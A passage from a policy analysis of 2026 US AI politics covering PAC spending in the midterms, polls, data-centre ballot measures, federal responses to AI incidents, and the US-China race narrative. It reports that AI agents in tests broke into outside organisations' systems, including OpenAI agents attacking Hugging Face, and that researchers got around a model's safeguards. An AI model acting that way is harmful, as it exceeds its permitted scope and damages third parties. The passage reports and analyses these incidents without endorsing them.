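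These rates mostly reflect whom each network chose to support. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance should expect about 43 winners out of 48, or 90%, even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future gave to plenty of candidates in safe seats, many with little record on AI, so its high success rate does not show that it changed any result.

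Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted that all 74 of its clear or likely favourites won, but only ten of its 18 candidates in competitive races did, and that about half its money went to losers. Leading the Future also did worse where the outcome was in doubt. It and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump carried by 18 points. Leading the Future's Republican arm spent more than $500,000 each on two House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both Republicans lost.

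These losses do not prove that the money was useless either, because Democrats won nearly everywhere. A useful test would be whether backed candidates beat forecasts made before the money arrived by more than similar candidates from the same party did without such support. For Graham, the comparison would be with Republicans who ran for the Senate in other conservative states, several of whom also lost.

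In 2024, Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, and he lost. In 2026, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from winning the state's other Senate seat, and he won. The comparison is rough because both his opponent and the national mood had changed, but it suggests that the mood mattered more than the extra $24 million.

The effect of campaign spending may be easier to find in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and cannot rely on party labels. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The group saw primaries as the best chance to make candidates known and to influence their approach to AI. Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina,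 who narrowly won her primary. Money is more likely to have affected a close result, but one race is not enough to show that it did.

A donor who wants a particular law needs winners who will vote for it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democratic beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails" and says AI could "destroy our kids". Researchers could learn more by comparing the votes of backed legislators over the next two years with those of similar members who received nothing than by counting how many won.

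### What exit polls found

Exit polls and post-election surveys seem to disagree about whether AI mattered to voters.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | The importance of AI and data centres in a vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
| Navigator Research | Each voter's five most important issues | 60% cost of living, 39% jobs and the economy; AI not among the leading issues |
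| Cygnal | The main reason for a vote | 1% AI, the lowest of all options |

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) gives the NBC figures, *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports the Navigator survey of 3,000 voters, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. The results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. A voter can call ten issues a major factor but name only one main reason. The NBC figure of 56% therefore shows that concern about AI was common, while the Cygnal figure shows that AI alone decided very few votes.

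The Navigator question may also understate concern about AI, because someone who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill would probably choose "cost of living". But many other things raise the cost of living, so nobody can tell from the survey how much of the 60% was related to AI.

### The votes on data centres

Opposition to data centres was clearest where people could vote on them directly. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that the side favouring limits won 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures that limited the centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that favoured development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of large projects.

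The record is impressive, but it doesn't represent the whole country. Ohio, where companies have planned or begun more than 200 projects, held 21 of the 41 contests. Nine of the 41 were non-binding. Many measures restrict only large sites, often those that use more than 25 megawatts, and projects that already have permits can mostly go ahead.

Campaigners and reporters often attribute opposition to data centers to electricity prices. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes residents who were already making hard choices about money and feared higher bills. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes a national survey of 1,000 adults in August that found more varied reasons. Asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and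 only 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed distrust of AI and its industry.

The survey also found that opponents of data centres favoured Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%, and that a link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences. Opposition to data centres may have won votes for Democrats, or people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidates' view. Many Republicans shared that opposition, with 52% opposing a local centre. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that most Republican voters opposed one in their area but still voted Republican. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott promised before the election to stop issuing permits, but he still lost.

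### Which vision won

The acceleration vision did worst in public. Even the candidates its supporters funded seldom campaigned on faster AI. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* found no techno-optimism in any of the campaigns. The race vision lost less because it has support in both parties. In late November the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both favoured adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

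Public First has a better claim to victory. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote major state AI laws, won House seats with its help. Carson called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the local votes were about land, water, power and noise, which have little to do with audits of advanced models. Voters' complaints were closest to the present-harms vision, though its founding texts cover bias and exploited workers more than electricity bills.

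Worry about jobs was also widespread. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek webinar that young union members in Michigan feared AI would eliminate careers they had only begun to train for. Evidence of concern about children's safety comes mostly from politicians. Lasher, McAdams and Leading the Future itself all promised to protect children, and the FRONTIER Act leaves states free to do so. This fits the earlier message tests in which jobs and children moved people more than extinction did, but it does not show how many votes the issue changed.

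Some politicians combine warnings of catastrophe with these more familiar grievances. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, spoke of "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan by opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). People who voted for such candidates because of their electricity bills may have strengthened the catastrophic-risk camp in Congress without sharing its view of the future.

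The industry's side notes that none of this is law yet. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," said Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, and Democrats have about 259 House seats. A network that lost its biggest bet of the general election can still succeed if it keeps enough allies to weaken a bill or block it, which takes 41 senators. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects lawmakers to fear voters more than the industry's money.

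But preemption faces the same obstacle, because it also needs an act of Congress. If Congress passes nothing, states can keep legislating, and Democrats will control at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers and 30 governorships. Leading the Future can protect companies from new federal rules by blocking bills, but blocking bills cannot create a single national standard. Public First's allies can more easily rely on state law while they wait, but they too need Republican votes for any federal minimum. Obernolte's support for Trahan's new version would make those votes easier to find.

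## How sudden events shift the balance between visions

When Leading the Future started raising money in August 2025, many of the events candidates would argue about in the midterms had not happened yet. Over the following year, an AI model proved able to find unknown flaws in software, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development. Events like these can change policy faster than years of argument, but people still have to decide what they mean and how to respond.

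### What the theories predict

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), described a *focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Officials therefore have little chance to prepare a response in private. People who had warned of the danger can point to the event as proof, while those who benefit from existing policy try to play it down. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress already had bills to work from, and it passed an oil spill law within 18 months, ending more than a decade of deadlock.

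Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave a broader account in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term *punctuated equilibrium* from evolutionary biology to describe long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. In stable periods, a small group of officials and interests controls an issue, helped by a widely accepted view of it. Such a group controlled American nuclear power while most people associated it with cheap energy and progress. After critics got people to associate it with accidents instead, courts, state regulators and other congressional committees got involved, and the original group lost control.

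The history of American AI policy could contradict either theory. If AI incidents worked as focusing events, official attention should have risen soon after them, and people who had given warnings should have gained influence, especially if they had a proposal ready. Evidence that officials had already planned to act, or that most of the gains in influence went to people who had never warned of the danger, would count against this theory. Punctuated equilibrium requires new agencies in charge, a new picture of AI, and a large change in policy that does not soon reverse. A few small steps under the same officials would count against it.

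The table lists the main federal steps on advanced AI from the Paris summit to December 2026.

| Date | Step | What changed | Whose proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance plays down safety in Paris | Words | Acceleration and race camps |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on examining models before release | A voluntary procedure for companies | The safety camp's testing, limited to cybersecurity |
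| 12 June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | A binding rule, lifted on 30 June | The race camp's export controls |
| September | Hotline with China for AI incidents | A promise between governments | A small part of the safety camp's international coordination |
| 29 September | White House accord | A voluntary promise | Outside evaluators, in a weaker form |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | A coordinating body without legal powers | The administration's own |
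| 16 and 23 November | Tighter rules on Chinese access to chips | Binding rules | The race camp's export controls |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | A more exact voluntary promise | The accord itself |

### From Paris to the June order

The administration's position changed little in the year after Vance's speech in Paris. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House science director Michael Kratsios favoured regulating AI sector by sector, and the summit's declaration emphasised voluntary measures led by industry, according to MeriTalk. The main federal action between the two summits was Trump's order against state AI laws.

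That spring Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models were now tools of strategic importance. Mythos Preview fits Birkland's definition only loosely, because it revealed a possible harm without causing any, and because Anthropic knew of the danger before the public did and could choose when to announce it.

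Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand. Lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributes the cancellation to concerns reportedly raised by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) mentions objections from several technology executives. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that a longer review of new models would slow releases.

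The order Trump signed on 2 June was widely described as scaled back, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. Both descriptions could be right. Shortening a review period changes only a few words, and the leaked draft may already have included that change.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that these provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing. Only federal agencies received binding instructions, such as a 30-day deadline to set up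 a clearinghouse for software flaws.

The catastrophic-risk camp had long asked for testing before release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as defending against cyberattacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body, had earlier agreements to examine models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but under the June order the NSA makes the main decision and NIST has only a consulting role.

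Other proposals were ready. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI published its plan for federal regulation in the same week as the order, while Altman was meeting congressional leaders and Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a draft bill. Eight days after the order, Amodei proposed rules modelled on those for aviation. Qualified outsiders would have to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. Trump's order covered only cyberattacks and did not require companies to take part.

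### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department acted after an American company reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards.

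This was the government's first binding restriction on a particular AI model, and officials had to stretch existing law to impose it. The law firm Mayer Brown explains that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and one of Anthropic's customers sued.

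Mueller, in his essay for the Internet Governance Project, says the department did exactly what the June order had promised not to do. This slightly overstates the case, because the order said only that its own section did not authorise licensing, and it left other laws unchanged. But that distinction did not help people who had lost access to the models.

The government soon retreated, exempting some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. DW reported that it had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Fortune (2026) quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI safety researchers use that word for making a system's behaviour match human intentions or values, but Lutnick applied it to national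 interests, which suits the race vision.

The controls lasted 18 days, but they probably made later requests harder to refuse. Critics cited by Mueller said the June review was voluntary in name only because the government could retaliate against a company that stayed out. They also objected that the tests were secret and allowed no appeal. In early August the White House brought the largest AI companies together to settle how the review would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy.

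### Amodei's essay and the replies

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

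He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast to control. And OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The actual attack had done very little economic harm.

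His plan had three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

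Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

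The two governments that mattered most were hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China and preserve American dominance. It had some grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and prevent any slowdown from letting China overtake the United States.

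Others suspected a commercial motive, because Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a public share offering, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. A coordinated slowdown could protect companies that already lead, although warning that one's own product may become uncontrollable would not usually attract investors. Amodei argued that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

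### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The six signing companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

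In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. The Associated Press reported that he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. They are only partly similar, because an auditor can assess a company's controls without the permanent, employee-like access he had asked for, and none of the accord's four promises limits the speed of development. He also welcomed the hotline with China, though diplomats may well have been preparing it before his essay appeared.

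The accord could still gain some legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that regulators could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and that customers could write the same controls into their contracts. The accord also leaves open whether its measures might become law. The law firm expects the measures to influence what courts and insurers regard as reasonable care, even for companies that did not sign.

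Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. The White House was now using the term as a patriotic name for all AI, while MIRI uses it for a technology it believes nobody should build. The order imposed no duties on companies, but it required officials to draft a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

### October to December

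On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton might let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards. By mid-October the force had started a 120-day programme and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

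On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but there is still no legal penalty if it hasn't.

Meanwhile, Congress was preparing stricter measures. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. Several of the bills that Crowell & Moring describes respond to the agents' break-ins. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed letting victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents, and the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that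 posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress for "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

A different kind of event brought binding rules much sooner. At the end of October, the *New York Times* reported intelligence concerns about a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. The company already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting such chips through data centres abroad, and a week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. Officials may have been working on the rule before the scandal. They also had an established legal tool, an agency to apply it and support in both parties, while advocates of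 controls on AI models had less of all three.

### Warnings, company interests and security agencies

If the events had convinced the government that earlier warnings were right, its response should have covered the dangers in those warnings. The June order covered only cyberattacks. The September accord also named biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways. That last danger closely matches what the agents did in July, which is fair evidence that the incidents widened the government's concerns. The July incidents cannot explain the June order, which Trump had nearly signed in May.

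The interests of AI companies explain why most of the measures were voluntary. Executives objected to the May order, and the accord lets them choose their own auditors. But not every company wanted voluntary measures. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted Trump's order to require testing. Two days later, the government's one binding rule on models took Anthropic's best products off the market. Compulsory testing might also suit Anthropic, since it can afford tests that smaller rivals cannot.

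The most convincing explanation for the June measures is that security agencies had gained an argument of their own. An official could worry about a foreign spy using Mythos 5 without believing that AI might escape human control. This explains why the order dealt with cyberattacks, why the NSA decided which models to examine, and why the government turned to export law. The agencies also wanted to use the technology as well as guard against it. Three days after the June order, Trump told them to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. This explanation fits the accord less well, since the accord gave the agencies no new powers. All three explanations rest on the timing and wording of public documents, and internal records could change this assessment.

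Birkland's theory fits these events fairly well. The July incidents drew official attention, and Amodei had a proposal ready, part of which the White House adopted. Punctuated equilibrium fits less well so far. Intelligence officials gained a larger role, but the binding control on models lasted less than three weeks. Baumgartner and Jones would reply that slow institutions such as Congress resist change until it comes all at once. Without a time limit, that reply would fit any outcome. If the Congress that sits from January 2027 to January 2029 passes no binding rule on advanced models, the events of 2026 should count against punctuated equilibrium.

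### One incident, several readings

Amodei wrote that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", which makes the incident a preview of losing control of AI. The White House and the companies treated it as a fault that good management could fix. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord should give people confidence that the technology "will work as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Alberto raises another possibility, "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". That reading suits the normal-technology camp, because the law already deals with negligent companies, and critics of present harms, who want to hold developers responsible for what their products do. In the race vision, the incident was no reason to slow down.

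People who already feared catastrophe disagreed about how much had to change. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful management is enough to make superintelligence safe.

An incident is unlikely to change someone's mind if their theory can already explain it. The attack on Hugging Face did not settle the disputes over causes and forecasts that Koçak and colleagues found among well-informed people. Those who expect disaster can say that stronger agents would have done far more damage, while those who don't can point out that OpenAI contained the agents and nobody was hurt. Amodei did change his mind, but only about when to slow down, since he had believed in the danger for years. Vance's position hardly changed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry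 accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord he was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

Some people heard only a garbled version of the attack. The Indian Express called it an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment", and Outlook India described an agent "deployed in a joint project" between the two companies. Both reports wrongly presented the victim of the break-in as a partner in the test, so their readers would have had much less reason for alarm.

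## How a story can narrow choices and make itself true

Governments and companies act on stories about the future before anyone can check them, and their actions can affect whether the stories come true. In the extreme case, a story causes the outcome it predicts, which the sociologist Robert Merton called a *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their savings. A story can also exclude options, because people who accept it stop thinking that certain responses are worth discussing.

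In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026), the legal scholar Claire Boine finds both effects in AI policy. She calls stories "central drivers" of that policy and gives two examples, the American race with China and the European Union's AI Act.

### Options that drop out of discussion

In a cold war, one side's gain is the other's loss, so each side tries to contain its rival and stay ahead. Boine argues that once American officials described AI in these terms, export controls and investment restrictions seemed necessary, while joint work on AI safety seemed naive or even dangerous. The response to Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 appearance on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists, where he called for international cooperation on regulating AI, fits her account. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing"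 with Chinese officials, and the head of an advocacy group funded by Meta said American lawmakers were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

People have also used the race to argue about matters that have little to do with China. The AI Now Institute finds such arguments in disputes over competition law, data privacy and state support for industry. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It used the race to support a request for looser copyright rules on training data, treating a dispute with writers as a question of national strength. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

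Governments may find it hard to abandon a story once they have spent money on it. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach call the result a "lock-in", because investments require returns and politicians have to deliver what they promised. The catastrophic-risk vision could narrow debate in a similar way if people treat superintelligence as inevitable, as AlgorithmWatch warns in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025).

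But the race story has not led to any one policy. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Under President Trump, David Sacks used it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible, so that the world would run on it. Both administrations assumed there was a race but disagreed about how to win it. The story seems to have limited officials' aims more than their methods, and even the aims were not fixed, since Washington agreed to a hotline with Beijing in September 2026. Not everyone in Washington accepted the story. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) expected many overlapping AI races rather than a contest between two countries, and CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) called the arms-race narrative a mistaken view that created new risks.

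### From a board game to a chip law

Boine traces the American race story back to Go, an ancient Chinese board game. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 by examining some 200 million positions a second, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, too many for that method. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Chinese authorities had banned live coverage of the match.

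Two months later, China's State Council published a plan to match the world's leaders in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that had frightened Americans into a space programme. In October 2018 *Wired* magazine published "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", which cited Lee. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported in March 2021 that the defeat of a human at Go had shocked other nations into action but not the United States. It asked for large subsidies for American chip factories. The $280 billion CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 included $52 billion for that purpose.

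The order of these events fits Boine's account, but each step also had other causes. The State Council had already made AI a priority of its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, eight months before the match against Lee Sedol. Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and in March 2017 the science minister, Wan Gang, said officials were preparing a national one. Ke Jie's defeat that May therefore came too late to start the plan. The 2016 match may have made it more ambitious, as Kai-Fu Lee suggests, but Lee invests in Chinese technology companies and had reason to tell a stirring story about them. Boine herself notes that many governments published AI strategies around then, starting with Canada in March 2017.

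The *Wired* article popularised the language of a cold war, but the alarm had already begun. Trump's National Security Strategy treated China as a rival in December 2017, and his tariffs followed in 2018. Congress created Schmidt's commission in August 2018, two months before the article appeared. Boine points to a leaked White House presentation that warned of Beijing "grabbing the commanding heights of the information domain", which echoes a phrase in the Chinese plan. This is weak evidence of copying, because English speakers had used the expression "commanding heights", associated with Lenin, for decades, and the presentation was about mobile networks.

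The link to the CHIPS Act is weaker still. Members of Congress introduced a bill for chip subsidies in June 2020, and Congress authorised the programme in January 2021, two months before the commission's final report. The commission may have helped through its interim recommendations, but a chip shortage was also closing car factories, which gave legislators from manufacturing states a reason to act unrelated to AI. The United States had also armed Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, for decades before worries about AI began, though Boine treats American military aid to Taiwan as a consequence of those worries.

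Military and trade interests would therefore probably have produced chip subsidies and hostility to China even if AlphaGo had lost. The story more clearly influenced the export controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer cites a *Wired* investigation that traced the main work on the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. The administration acted partly on the belief that whichever country first built AGI would gain irreversible dominance, and people close to that belief helped write the rule. But defence officials also had ordinary reasons to deny an adversary good chips.

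### Fiction and rivalry

Researchers worried about the effects of race talk before the *Wired* article appeared. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both the narrative and an actual race could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to neglect safety. They asked how researchers could describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation. They also accepted that race language reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambition to lead.

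Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). China's published plans largely support him. Its AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Transformer also found no concerted effort by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would need to do.

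Some of the people who tell the story also profit from it, though that doesn't make their claims false. The chief executive of Scale AI, a data company that had won a $249 million defence contract, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China and then started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres.

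People who believe the rivalry is real have evidence too. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips. China's 2017 plan called AI a new focus of international competition, though it did not name the United States. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for it. *AI and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between the superpowers. A government could also leave a secret project out of its published plans, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "in public".

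Both sides have a good case, but they are describing different contests. The United States and China do compete over chips, markets and military uses of AI. There is much less evidence that China is rushing to build superintelligence because it expects whoever gets there first to dominate the world. Governments can compete over chips while keeping strict safety rules, but someone who believes the first to build superintelligence will dominate permanently has a reason to drop those rules.

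The distinction also helps in judging how far the prophecy has fulfilled itself. Boine thinks that American efforts to contain China probably pushed it to develop AI faster. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that limits on chip sales were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the two countries' measures as a "snowball effect". But China had set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, so American controls sped up a policy that already existed. China has not yet joined a race for superintelligence, although Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold.

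One report from Shanghai suggests how that might happen. Sacks of New America attended a conference there in the summer of 2025, when the White House released its AI Action Plan. The plan's first line describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but a self-fulfilling race would need the effect it describes, in which one country's words weaken advocates of caution in the other.

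### When belief decides the outcome

A simple game shows when a story about a rival can change what a government should do. Two governments each choose whether to race or show restraint, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to the government making the choice.

| Our choice | The other side shows restraint | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
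| Racing | 3 | 2 |

In this version, joint restraint is the best outcome for both governments, perhaps because it gives them time to make AI safe. The danger is being the only one to hold back. If *p* is the chance that the other side races, the average values are

restraint = 4 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 4 − 4*p*

racing = 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* = 3 − *p*

Restraint is better when 4 − 4*p* is greater than 3 − *p*, that is, when *p* is below one third. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is racing. Restraint is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they should hold back. If a report persuades them that the chance is 50%, restraint falls to 2 and racing to 2.5, so they should race, even though nothing about China has changed. Chinese officials see the new American data centres, raise their estimate of the chance that America is racing, and start racing too. Both countries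 end up with 2 when they could have had 4, and the report looks accurate.

Now suppose that the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5 − 3*p*, which is greater than 4 − 4*p* whatever the value of *p*. A government would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, so neither a story about the rival's intentions nor better information about China would change its decision. To avoid a race, the two governments would need an agreement that changed the payoffs, for example by detecting and punishing any country that raced.

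Whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5 depends partly on what people believe. A Lowy Institute article explains the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as enough technological superiority for "complete world domination". Anyone who expects such a prize will value racing alone very highly. A second Lowy Institute article does so, and describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Contributors to Lawfare think the value is much lower, because the competition has no finish line and rivals quickly copy what the leader learns.

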